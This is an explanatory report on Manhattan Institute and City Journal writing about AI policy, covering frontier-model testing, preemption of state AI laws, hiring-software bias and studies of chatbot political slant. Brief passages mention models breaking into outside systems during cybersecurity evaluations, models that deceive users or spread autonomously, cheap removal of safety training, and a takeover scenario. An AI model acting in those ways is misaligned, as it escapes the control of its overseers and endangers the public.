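# The Manhattan Institute and City Journal on Artificial Intelligence, 2023–2026

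## What is the Manhattan Institute, and how would its authors oversee the most powerful AI?

The Manhattan Institute, founded in 1978, is a free-market think tank in New York. Since 1990 it has published City Journal, which it calls a "cultural and political quarterly" in *Brian C. Anderson*, its profile of the magazine's editor. City Journal also has a website, a daily newsletter and a podcast. Both institute staff and outside writers contribute to it.

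The Manhattan Institute and City Journal made their name on the American right in the 1990s, when New York mayor Rudolph Giuliani took up ideas about policing and welfare that their writers had promoted. Their best-known figure today is Christopher Rufo, a senior fellow whose campaigns against critical race theory and diversity programmes shaped Republican policy in several states and then in Washington.

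Rufo's interest in AI grew out of that quarrel. Robert VerBruggen, another staff fellow, writes about domestic policy more broadly. Nick Whitaker is the fellow whose main subject is AI. He is a founder of the magazine Works in Progress and previously worked on technology and security at the RAND Corporation. Outside contributors write much of the institute's other work on AI. Adam Thierer, who argues for light regulation of technology, works at the R Street Institute, a separate free-market think tank in Washington. David Rozado, who measures the political leanings of chatbots, works at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand.

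These people each speak only for themselves, and they disagree most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Whitaker expects these models to become instruments of military power within years and wants the government to test them. A City Journal essayist responded to similar forecasts by denying that progress was speeding up.

### Whitaker's plan for frontier models

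In July 2024 the institute published Whitaker's *A Playbook for AI Policy* as advice for whoever took office the following January. Lawmakers had by then introduced more than 680 AI bills in Congress and the states, and Whitaker thought many of them far too broad. His plan focuses on "broadly capable" models, because a system that can do almost any task may have dangerous abilities that its makers never intended. It sets aside most AI as "narrow", meaning that a system does one kind of job, such as detecting breast cancer or translating text. He regards narrow systems as a continuation of ordinary software, and would leave those that give medical, financial or legal advice to the regulators who already oversee those fields. He makes an exception for narrow systems with military or intelligence uses, which he does not set aside.

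Whitaker identifies those models by the amount of computation used to train them, which developers can estimate in advance. Research on "scaling laws" has found that a model's general strength rises predictably with its size, data and computation. Scaling laws do not predict particular skills, though. GPT-4, for example, played chess much better than anyone had expected. Officials would therefore use the count of operations only to decide which models to test. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the European Union's AI Act, and Whitaker would keep it. Above that threshold, the developer and the federal AI Safety Institute, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would both test the model. They would check whether it could help build weapons of mass destruction, assist military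 operations, persuade people with superhuman skill, "survive and spread" on its own, or greatly strengthen hostile actors in some other way. They would also have to consider the model without its safeguards. Whitaker cites researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model that anyone can download, for less than $200.

Whitaker would adjust the threshold as evidence came in. If a generation of models at around 10^27 operations proved harmless, he would raise the threshold and stop requiring tests at that size. He does not work through the opposite case, in which better algorithms bring dangerous abilities to models below the threshold, and a review that looked only for reasons to raise it would miss those models. He reports that in image recognition, algorithmic progress halves the computation needed for a given result every nine months. If language models kept the same pace,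 a result that took 10^26 operations in July 2024 would take an eighth of that by October 2026, and the model would escape testing.

The plan is thinnest on what happens after a bad test result. If tests show that a model is a significant military asset, the Commerce Department would control its export. For a model that poses major risks at home, Whitaker asks only for "further planning" on safe deployment. He proposes no licence and gives no official the power to stop a release. He also wants companies that make DNA to order to screen for bioweapons and check who their customers are, so that a person with an AI-written recipe would still struggle to get the materials. Washington would bring this about through conditions on research grants and government purchases.

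Whitaker would also require developers to report incidents, following a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours. An incident would be any case in which an AI system causes or nearly causes major harm, acts on its own in ways nobody intended, or deceives users. The duties would be stricter for frontier models and for AI in fields such as policing and the military. His examples in 2024 included a driverless taxi that drove away from the police and an airline chatbot that gave a customer a refund the airline had not meant to offer. The definition is too loose to enforce, since chatbots mislead users every day without anyone intending it. Whitaker concedes that it needs more work, which he would leave to CISA and the AI Safety Institute.

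To fund this work, Whitaker wants American spending to match the roughly £100 million a year that he attributes to Britain's counterpart institute. He compares that figure with the $65 million that Biden had requested for AI programmes across the Commerce Department. He would also pay government AI specialists at least 30% above the normal federal scale. With more money and staff, the AI Safety Institute could also work on the labs' "scaling policies", which are public commitments about what a company would do if a new model raised safety problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each written their own, and critics complained that these policies left out basic elements of risk management, such as a stated level of tolerable risk. Whitaker wants a common standard, partly so that defence and intelligence agencies know beforehand how each lab would react in an emergency.

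He argues throughout from national security. He leaves the political slant of consumer chatbots to the market. He gives as much space to energy, chips and skilled immigration as to testing, because he thinks America must stay ahead of China to be safe. "There is no responsible approach to AI that allows our adversaries to win," he writes. On that view, a safety rule that slowed American labs enough would make the country less safe, which explains why he applies the rules to so few models.

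Developers steer their models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people grade a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers that score well. Whitaker also warns that this method is likely to fail for superhuman models, because people could no longer judge their work. He adds that models which learn by trial and error may be more prone to unintended behaviour than models which imitate human text. He wants federal agencies to fund possible remedies, including the use of AI to help grade AI and research into how models reach their answers. Even if these remedies come too late, his plan leaves the decision to release a model with the company.

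### The reply to "AI 2027"

The Playbook brought Whitaker attention from people who fear advanced AI. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for safety legislation, interviewed him for its podcast, and in *A Playbook for AI* (2024) it introduced the Manhattan Institute as an organisation "with some answers". City Journal soon published a much less friendly account of the AI safety movement.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve faster than people can control. In one ending, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Brian Chau replied in City Journal soon afterwards. Chau is a former machine-learning engineer and the head of Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group, according to a biographical note in The Federalist. In his newsletter, From the New World,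 he wrote that the scenario deserved "derisive tweets" more than a formal rebuttal, but that it gave him a chance to teach people about S-curves.

An S-curve is growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Chau holds that every major research field has followed this pattern, from antibiotics to railroads to computer processors, as useful discoveries became rarer. He says the forecasters assume that AI progress will compound at a steady or rising rate without interruption. To explain how AI could follow an S-curve, he quotes the economist Robin Hanson. Tasks differ enormously in how much computing power they require, and Hanson supposes that these requirements follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. If computing power grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in a straight line, and AI moves across the bell curve at constant speed. Chau infers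 that AI may now be reaching the hardest problems. "Progress is slowing, not accelerating," he writes, though he allows that it has not stopped.

Hanson's model does not support that inference. Let x be the logarithm of the available computing power, and let μ and σ be the mean and the spread of the bell curve. The share of tasks within AI's reach is then Φ((x − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As x rises steadily, this share grows faster and faster until x reaches μ, where AI can do half of all the tasks, and then its growth slows. If Chau is right that the slowdown has begun, then AI can already do half of the tasks, which does not fit the "mundane" trajectory he describes. The model also takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas the forecasters' central idea, which Chau rejects without examining, is that AI will speed up the research that makes AI better.

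His evidence for a slowdown was also thin. In From the New World's *Progressive "Groups", AI, and Diminishing Returns*, written after the 2024 election, he had relied on a Bloomberg article about disappointing results from scaling at the leading companies. But scaling is only one method of improving AI, and Whitaker had already written in the Playbook that labs were investing in another, reinforcement learning, to get beyond imitating human text.

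Chau was wrong to claim that AI progress was already leveling off. *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank on the right, puts the doubling time for the length of task that AI can reliably complete at five to seven months. At that rate, the length grows between sixfold and twelvefold in eighteen months. The paper adds that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day that University of Pennsylvania researchers argued this curve was an S-curve about to flatten. By August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone could download, had reached the frontier. Progress may still level off one day, since the lower half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential.

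Chau also argued from cost, and that argument does not depend on S-curves. He cited Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), who put the cost of complying with existing AI regulation at between $4 billion and $177 billion, a range too wide to settle much. Rinehart also estimated that a single regulation, the "BIS reporting rule", could take a business up to 1,140 hours. This was the Commerce Department's draft rule for carrying out Biden's reporting requirement, so Chau was objecting to the threshold that Whitaker wanted to keep. Chau multiplied such burdens across "tens of thousands of companies", but a threshold of 10^26 operations reaches only the few developers who can afford training on that scale.

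City Journal has never adopted Chau's view of progress as its house position. In an earlier essay, *Something Like Fire*, a contributor wrote that information technology was advancing at a "double-exponential rate". The magazine's 2026 coverage also starts far from Chau's view. An essay it ran in late April, which RealClearBooks carried in May as *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026), opens with technology commentators who concluded at the end of 2025 that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Updates to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had persuaded them. The essayist reports their view without adopting it, but treats the advance as more than a convenience for programmers. The editors' newsletter of April 30 presented the AI debate as politicians on both left and right pushing back against the technology, and gave Bernie Sanders and Ron DeSantis as examples. *America Has Reached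 a Turning Point for AI Policy* (2026) followed two weeks later, with a summary line about choices that will shape the country's "economy, state capacity, and strategic position". Those are Whitaker's themes, in nearly his words. The magazine's starting point has moved towards his, though this does not mean that Chau has changed his mind.

### What became of the proposals after January 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office, which ended the federal reporting threshold. Thresholds survive in state law, and California's SB 53 uses the same 10^26 figure as Biden's order. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that computation is still the most common way for laws to define a frontier model.

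The AI Safety Institute also survived, though the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as Platformer reported in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The AI Action Plan, the administration's general AI strategy of July 2025, gave CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for national-security risks, which was close to what Whitaker had asked for. But the legislative framework that the White House sent Congress in March 2026 contained nothing on safety evaluations or scaling policies, as the Technology Policy Institute pointed out in *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*.

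Policy changed that spring, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised alarm about AI that can find and exploit software flaws. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that on May 5 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. The tests concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Those areas cover the core of Whitaker's list, but not superhuman persuasion or the ability to spread autonomously.

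An executive order took longer. Trump invited technology executives to a signing on May 21 but called it off while some were still travelling. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) describes the abandoned version as a voluntary scheme in which companies could submit models up to 90 days before release. Trump said he feared it would get in the way of America's lead. On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, which cut the testing period to 30 days, according to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. Under the order, a developer may ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" and may then give officials early access. Lawfare called this part of the order "conspicuously hands-off". Whitaker's proposal would have made testing compulsory for models selected by a numerical threshold.

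Officials still exerted a good deal of pressure outside the order. Amazon took its concerns about an Anthropic model to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) describes oversight running through "improvised channels". In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, a free-market critic at AEI accused the Commerce Department of having "strong-armed" Anthropic into changing its safety protocols, and objected that companies now had to satisfy standards devised in secret. The complaint supports something like the Playbook, because published criteria and a fixed threshold would give a company grounds to contest a decision and leave officials less room to favour one lab over another.

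Scaling policies spread without any federal standard. Whitaker counted three in 2024, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve companies with published policies. Compulsory incident reporting has made the least progress in Washington, since neither the testing agreements nor the June order created it. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations, the kind of unintended autonomous action that Whitaker wanted companies to be legally required to report.

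The administration's broadest step so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These could become the common measure that Whitaker wanted for scaling policies, but a company that fell short of them would violate only a voluntary commitment.

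## Why do they want Washington to override state AI laws?

Washington has relied mostly on voluntary commitments from AI companies, so the states have written most of the binding rules. Adam Thierer set out the case against those rules in City Journal on July 25, 2025, two days after Trump published the AI Action Plan. He wants federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state law on the same subject. His argument runs as follows:

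1. States and localities are considering more than 1,000 AI-related measures. California, New York, Colorado and Illinois, all run by Democrats, account for over 240 of them.
2. States that large set the rules for the whole country, Republican states included.
3. The rules contradict one another, and small firms will struggle most with the cost. State proposals in 2024 contained 57 different definitions of AI or of automated decision systems.
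4. A fragmented market grows more slowly, which helps China.
5. Congress has overridden state rules before to protect national markets, in airlines, telecoms and internet commerce.

Congress should therefore do the same for AI.

The count of measures is weak evidence. Thierer calls them "laws", but they were bills. Most bills in any legislature die, and he does not say how many of these passed. "AI-related" is also a loose label that could cover both a bill to fund AI training and one to restrict a product. The four states he singles out hold about 23% of the American population, so their quarter of the bills is roughly proportional.

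Thierer's argument also relies on both fragmentation and domination by large states, which are in tension. If every company ends up following California, the country has a single standard, though perhaps a bad one. A patchwork is costly only where states with market power contradict each other. His point about small firms depends on the law in question. California's SB 53, passed two months after he wrote, spares small firms because it applies only to developers of frontier models. His worry has more force for Colorado's law, which covered ordinary businesses that used AI in hiring or lending.

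The precedents support something narrower than a ban on state rules with no federal rules to replace them. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it stopped states from setting fares and routes, but federal officials kept regulating safety. Thierer himself writes that Congress replaced state telecoms rules with a "national framework". The closest precedent for a ban alone is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which dealt only with taxes. Whitaker's plan for federal testing of frontier models could be part of a national framework, but Thierer says Trump was right to undo Biden's "new AI safety bureaucracy".

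### Disparate impact and hiring software

Thierer's most specific complaint is that Colorado chose a disparate-impact standard for AI. He refers readers to an essay on the subject by Robert VerBruggen in City Journal's Summer 2025 issue.

Disparate impact is the legal doctrine under which a neutral rule can be unlawful discrimination because its results differ between groups, without proof of intent. Suppose that a firm's screening software recommends 120 of 200 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants. The rates are 60% and 42%, and the second divided by the first is 0.70. Federal guidance treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, which gives the "four-fifths rule" its name. The gap must also be too large to put down to luck, so analysts divide the difference in rates by its standard error:

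z = (0.42 − 0.60) / √(0.54 × 0.46 × (1/100 + 1/200)) ≈ −2.95

Here 0.54 is the share of all 300 applicants whom the software recommended. A z value beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as significant, so this firm needs to explain the gap. If the software had instead recommended 12 of 20 white applicants and 4 of 10 Black applicants, the ratio would be even lower, at 0.67, but z would be about −1.04 and chance could easily account for the gap.

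The firm can still defend itself by showing that its criteria relate to the job and that the business needs them. The applicants can then answer that another method would work just as well and produce a smaller gap.

Opponents of the doctrine worry about what cautious employers do before a case ever reaches court. The firm in the example could reach four-fifths by recommending any six more Black applicants. The Washington Examiner's *Justice Department sets stage for end of racial hiring quotas* describes employers as trapped between practices with unequal results and illegal quotas. The article cites New Haven, Connecticut, where 118 firefighters took a test for 15 management posts and none of the 27 Black candidates finished in the top 15. The city threw out the results, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that doing so was illegal.

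The Reason Foundation's *Colorado's attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won't protect consumers* objects that most discrimination plaintiffs in Colorado have to prove intent, whereas the AI law let them rely on statistical patterns. Roland Fryer, a Harvard economist and Manhattan Institute fellow, argues more generally that regulators cannot see a company's true costs or motives, and that the company, knowing this, behaves strategically. He writes that one anti-discrimination rule increases discrimination in practice.

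Civil rights groups reply that intent is the wrong test for software. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of such groups, says in *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* that a model that never sees an applicant's race can still sort people by it through proxies such as ZIP codes. The coalition accepts that a tool that measured skills accurately might be fairer than a prejudiced manager. In *When Machines Discriminate*, it argues that liability gives developers a reason to test for skewed results and fix them. In *Trump's Executive Order*, it responds to the concern about quotas by saying that Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, bans them, and that the disparate-impact doctrine allows considerable variation before requiring any justification.

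That reply is only a partial answer, because a ban on quotas does not remove the temptation to adjust scores quietly. But software makes the doctrine easier to apply honestly than it was in New Haven. Anyone with access to a model can rerun its decisions with one criterion removed, which is impossible with a manager's decisions, and can look for a version that picks good workers with a smaller gap.

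The administration has sided with the critics. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to abandon disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and that December the Justice Department repealed its provision applying the doctrine to recipients of federal money (Banks et al., Stanford Law Review Online, 2026). But Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, so job applicants can still sue under it.

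### What 4 million applications show

Until recently, this argument went on with little evidence from hiring software in use. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of one vendor, pymetrics, from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, altruism and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5.

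Taken all together, the recommendations pass the four-fifths test. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But American guidelines apply the test job by job, and there the picture changes:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that failed the test for this group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
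| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most-favoured group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These figures already correct for testing hundreds of positions at once, which would otherwise produce some failures by chance. The result is awkward for pymetrics, which tries to remove such gaps from every model before using it.

It is less clear what the result means in law. The researchers did not measure whether the games predict good work, and an employer's defence would depend on that. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the team's own summary, says the tools "increase racial bias", but the data cannot show this because the researchers had no human screeners to compare with the software. About 60% of applicants did not give their race. The researchers expect that this led them to undercount the failures, partly because they had to leave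 out positions where fewer than 30 people reported it. Many applicants were outside the United States, and London was the most common city, so some of the failures concern jobs that American law does not govern. The records also end before employers began to screen people with large language models.

Even so, the study exposes a flaw in one of the local laws that critics dislike. New York City requires companies to commission an annual bias audit of their hiring tools. The city's guidance lets an auditor use a vendor's pooled data from several employers, and pooling made pymetrics appear unbiased. A business can therefore pay for an audit that misses bias.

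Bommasani and colleagues also found that one vendor's models tend to reject the same people. Among applicants to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, more than one would expect if each employer had decided independently. To bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, a person would have to apply to about 25 positions instead of 10. Since a single vendor serves employers in many states, this is a fair argument for a national rule on hiring software, but not for having no rule.

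### The rise and repeal of Colorado's law

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Colorado's SB 24-205 in May 2024. The law required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to guard against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring, lending and school admissions, and to make disclosures and reports. Polis had doubts from the start and asked legislators to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. He also asked Congress to preempt it, and Thierer quotes him on this. Legislators later moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

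Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law on April 9, 2026. Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case. It argued that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection bars Colorado from requiring companies to prevent unintended disparate impact, and from exempting algorithms that discriminate to advance "diversity" or redress past discrimination. Accepting the first argument would threaten much more than Colorado's law, because Title VII places a similar requirement on employers. The Leadership Conference traces that argument to Justice Antonin Scalia's concurring opinion in the New Haven case and says it does not account for later Supreme Court decisions. The second argument is narrower and looks stronger, since it concerns deliberate discrimination. Officials also accused Colorado of forcing "woke DEI ideology" into AI products, a charge similar to the one behind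 Trump's order on federal purchases of AI models.

On May 14, Colorado replaced the law with SB 26-189, dropping most of what xAI had sued over. The new law requires employers to tell workers when they use AI to guide hiring, promotion and firing. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes the change as part of a wider move among states from bias audits towards disclosure. Companies have until January 1, 2027 to comply, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The state's attorney general scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for October 26. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that month that xAI's case was continuing and enforcement was suspended.

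So Colorado repealed Thierer's best example without an act of Congress. Federal pressure may have hurried the repeal, but The American Conservative reported that legislators were already working on a slimmer version of the law amid complaints from local businesses. In July 2026, the administration's proposal against state AI laws still cited the repealed Colorado law, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

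### Preemption in Congress and the conservative dissent

In May 2025, the House passed the moratorium, which would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, as part of Trump's large tax and spending bill. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed the amendment. She feared that the moratorium would let technology companies keep exploiting children and artists. Thierer wrote his essay three weeks later to urge Congress to try again.

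On December 11, 2025, Trump went ahead without Congress and signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. Such an order leaves state laws in force until a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed every federal move towards preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

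Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most serious attempt at a compromise in June 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Unlike the moratorium, the draft offers a federal rule in exchange for the state rules it displaces, as Thierer's precedents did. But it would preempt less than he wants, since a law on how employers use AI, such as either of Colorado's, does not obviously target the development of models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

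Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that by mid-September Congress was no closer to agreement and Trump still opposed regulation. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Lawfare's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive, though a federal standard may become more likely.

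The 99–1 majority included Republicans as well as Democrats. Many conservatives want AI regulated to protect children, workers and families, and while Congress does nothing, that leaves the states. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025) makes a conservative case for regulation and argues that Biden-era talk of existential risk made the subject sound like climate activism. Daniel Castro, who thinks this camp would hold the industry back, lists its concerns in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*: lost jobs, children's exposure to the technology, environmental damage and the concentration of corporate power. He notes that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, has found common cause with Bernie Sanders on AI.

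On workers, City Journal has given a different answer, which is to deregulate. *"Pro-Worker AI" Means Deregulation*, published in March 2026, calls on states in its subtitle to "remove onerous restrictions on labor". On children, the administration has already made a concession. Its December order asked for draft legislation to preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety. Thierer's essay mentions neither children nor families. He presents state regulation as a progressive project, so he has no reply to a Republican legislator who wants to restrict chatbots for teenagers.

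## What do they mean by "woke AI", and what does their evidence show?

The Manhattan Institute was complaining about progressive values in AI more than two years before Thierer attacked Colorado's law. Critics on the right say developers have built "woke AI", meaning models designed to favour left-wing views on race, sex and identity. Their best-known example is from early 2024, when Google's Gemini drew America's founding fathers as Black and Asian men. Michigan Public (2025) recounts that Google apologised and said it had overcorrected for diversity. Critics also often cite a chatbot that told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

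Gemini's pictures were factually wrong, as a historian of any party could confirm. The answer about the apocalypse was a moral judgement that most people would find absurd but nobody could disprove by looking up facts. The institute's research on political slant, all of it by David Rozado, deals mainly with judgements of this kind.

### Rozado's tests of political slant

Rozado's *Danger in the Machine* (2023) reports an experiment from that January, weeks after ChatGPT's release. He asked ChatGPT every question from 15 political quizzes and entered its replies in the quizzes' online versions. Its answers scored left of centre on 14 quizzes and moderate on the other. They opposed the death penalty and favoured more immigration and higher taxes on the wealthy, but when he asked about its politics, it mostly replied that it had none. The quizzes define the centre differently, though, and some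 of the answers were mainstream, such as one that favoured having a minimum wage, which US federal law has set since 1938.

Rozado also tested the filter that OpenAI used to catch hateful text. He combined 356 insulting adjectives with 19 sentence templates and aimed the 6,764 resulting sentences at one group after another. The filter rated insults to women as hateful more readily than identical insults to men, and insults to Democrats more readily than identical insults to Republicans. Whether the target was women or men accounted for about 8% of the variation in its scores, and the target's party for about 2%. This test gives clearer evidence than the quizzes because it doesn't depend on a judgment about where the political centre lies. The filter also gave little protection to old people or the poor, so its results were not uniformly progressive.

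He then trained a model closely related to ChatGPT on 354 right-leaning quiz answers and 224 longer ones, some inspired by Milton Friedman and Thomas Sowell. The result, RightWingGPT, cost less than $300 and scored right of centre on quizzes he had kept out of its training. He meant it as a warning about how cheaply anyone could build a chatbot for one political camp.

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose from a fixed list of opinions, so Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, added three measures to the quizzes and applied all four to 20 conversational models:

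1. He compared the models' wording with speeches in Congress from 2010 to 2022.
2. He had another model, GPT-4o-mini, label their policy recommendations on 27 topics as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
3. GPT-4o-mini also rated how warmly they wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists.
4. He gave each model three political quizzes, ten times each.

For the comparison with Congress he picked 2,000 two-word phrases, half of them typical of Democrats ("gun violence") and half of Republicans ("tax increases"). Let P be the share of each phrase in a model's text and Q its share in one party's speeches. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they move apart:

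JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

A model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means that it writes more like a Democrat. All 20 models scored below zero. Their policy recommendations leaned left too, and they tended to write more warmly about figures on the left. Rozado put the four results on a common scale and averaged them. The ranking runs from the least biased model to the most:

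| Rank | Model | Rank | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google Gemma 1.1 2b | 11 | Meta Llama 2 70b |
| 2 | xAI Grok Beta | 12 | Meta Llama 3 8B |
| 3 | Mistral 7B | 13 | Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku |
| 4 | Meta Llama 2 7b | 14 | Meta Llama 3 70B |
| 5 | Hugging Face Zephyr 7B | 15 | OpenAI GPT-4 Turbo |
| 6 | Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | Google Gemma 1.1 7b |
| 7 | Mistral Mixtral 8x7B | 17 | OpenAI GPT-4o |
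| 8 | Anthropic Claude 3 Opus | 18 | Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral 8x7B |
| 9 | Meta Llama 2 13b | 19 | Google Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| 10 | OpenAI GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20 | Google Gemini 1.5 Flash |

Even Grok, which Elon Musk promotes as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, leaned moderately left.

It is harder to say how far any of these models stood from neutral. Rozado checked the wording measure on a million articles from 48 news outlets, and its scores correlated strongly (0.80) with outside ratings of the outlets' politics. The measure can therefore put outlets in roughly the right order, but the correlation would be the same if every score were shifted left by an equal amount, so it doesn't show where the centre is. The zero point may well be off, because a model that Rozado had trained to be conservative used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones. He suggests that the Democrats'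 favourite phrases may be more common in everyday English. His prompts may also have tilted the policy measure, since asking for ways to "refine" a policy invites suggestions for government action. Still, the chatbots of 2024 probably did lean left, because all four measures found a left lean and four different flaws are unlikely to have all produced the same error.

Motoki et al. (2025) found that ChatGPT's values differed from the average American's, but that the size and direction of its slant depended on the theme. ChatGPT also repeatedly refused to write in support of some mainstream positions, citing misinformation and bias. In *Beyond partisan leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare models topic by topic because they think invented personas and predefined ideological categories can distort the answers. Models also often avoid ideological questions when a test lets them,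 so a quiz that demands an answer records their caution as a position. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so neither can settle how the chatbots of late 2026 lean.

### Where the slant comes from, and whether it is an error

The venture capitalist and Trump adviser Marc Andreessen said such bias is "100% intentional," according to WCCB Charlotte's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*. He described teams of employees who write political rules into the models. Google's explanation of the Gemini pictures only partly supports him. Its staff had wanted the system to show a range of people, but not when it depicted the founding fathers.

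Rozado is more cautious about the role of ordinary text. He tested six base models, which are trained on raw text but not on conversation. Three of his four measures put them slightly left of centre, so some of the slant may come from that text. He mentions Wikipedia, journalism and academic papers, but thinks they make up only a small part of the training data, and he calls the source of the slant an open question. Conversational models lean further left, possibly because the people who grade their answers unintentionally reward their own opinions or what they think their employer wants. Rozado also allows that later training may add no slant, because base models write so incoherently that any slant they already have is hard to detect.

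His ranking contains some evidence on this that he does not discuss. Mistral's Mixtral came seventh and Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral came eighteenth, although both started from the same base model. Later training probably explains much of that gap. But Google's two Gemma models came first and sixteenth, and its two Gemini models came last. A company set on imposing a political line would be unlikely to produce such a spread, unless the smallest Gemma scored well only because it wrote poorly. Developers' training choices therefore affect their models' politics, but nothing here shows that developers intended the result.

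Rozado separates questions that evidence can settle from those it cannot. He thinks a chatbot may say that vaccines do not cause autism, but he does not want it to take a side on abortion, immigration quotas or the death penalty. If it does, he worries that people will all absorb the same opinions, or that half the country will stop trusting AI. His best complaint is that ChatGPT claimed to be neutral in 2023 while taking sides, which was false whatever one thinks of its opinions.

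Other definitions of "neutral" are less convincing. If it means halfway between the parties in Congress, the centre moves after each election. A chatbot would still be taking sides if it agreed with the average American on everything, which is the benchmark Motoki et al. used.

### Choosing between two people

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) turned from models' statements to their decisions. He gave 20 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, two documents at a time and asked them to pick a person. Being picked was welcome in 12 scenarios, such as a promotion, a mortgage or an organ transplant, and unwelcome in another 12, such as a layoff or an eviction. Each pair appeared twice, with the sex labels swapped the second time. A model that always chose the better document would pick the woman once and the man once, so any departure from an even split must come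 from the labels or from chance.

| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Welcome outcome, sex stated | Women chosen 56.4% of the time |
| Welcome outcome, first names only | Women chosen 54.1% |
| Unwelcome outcome, sex stated | Men chosen 51.3% |
| Welcome outcome, by position in the prompt | First-listed person chosen 57.2% |

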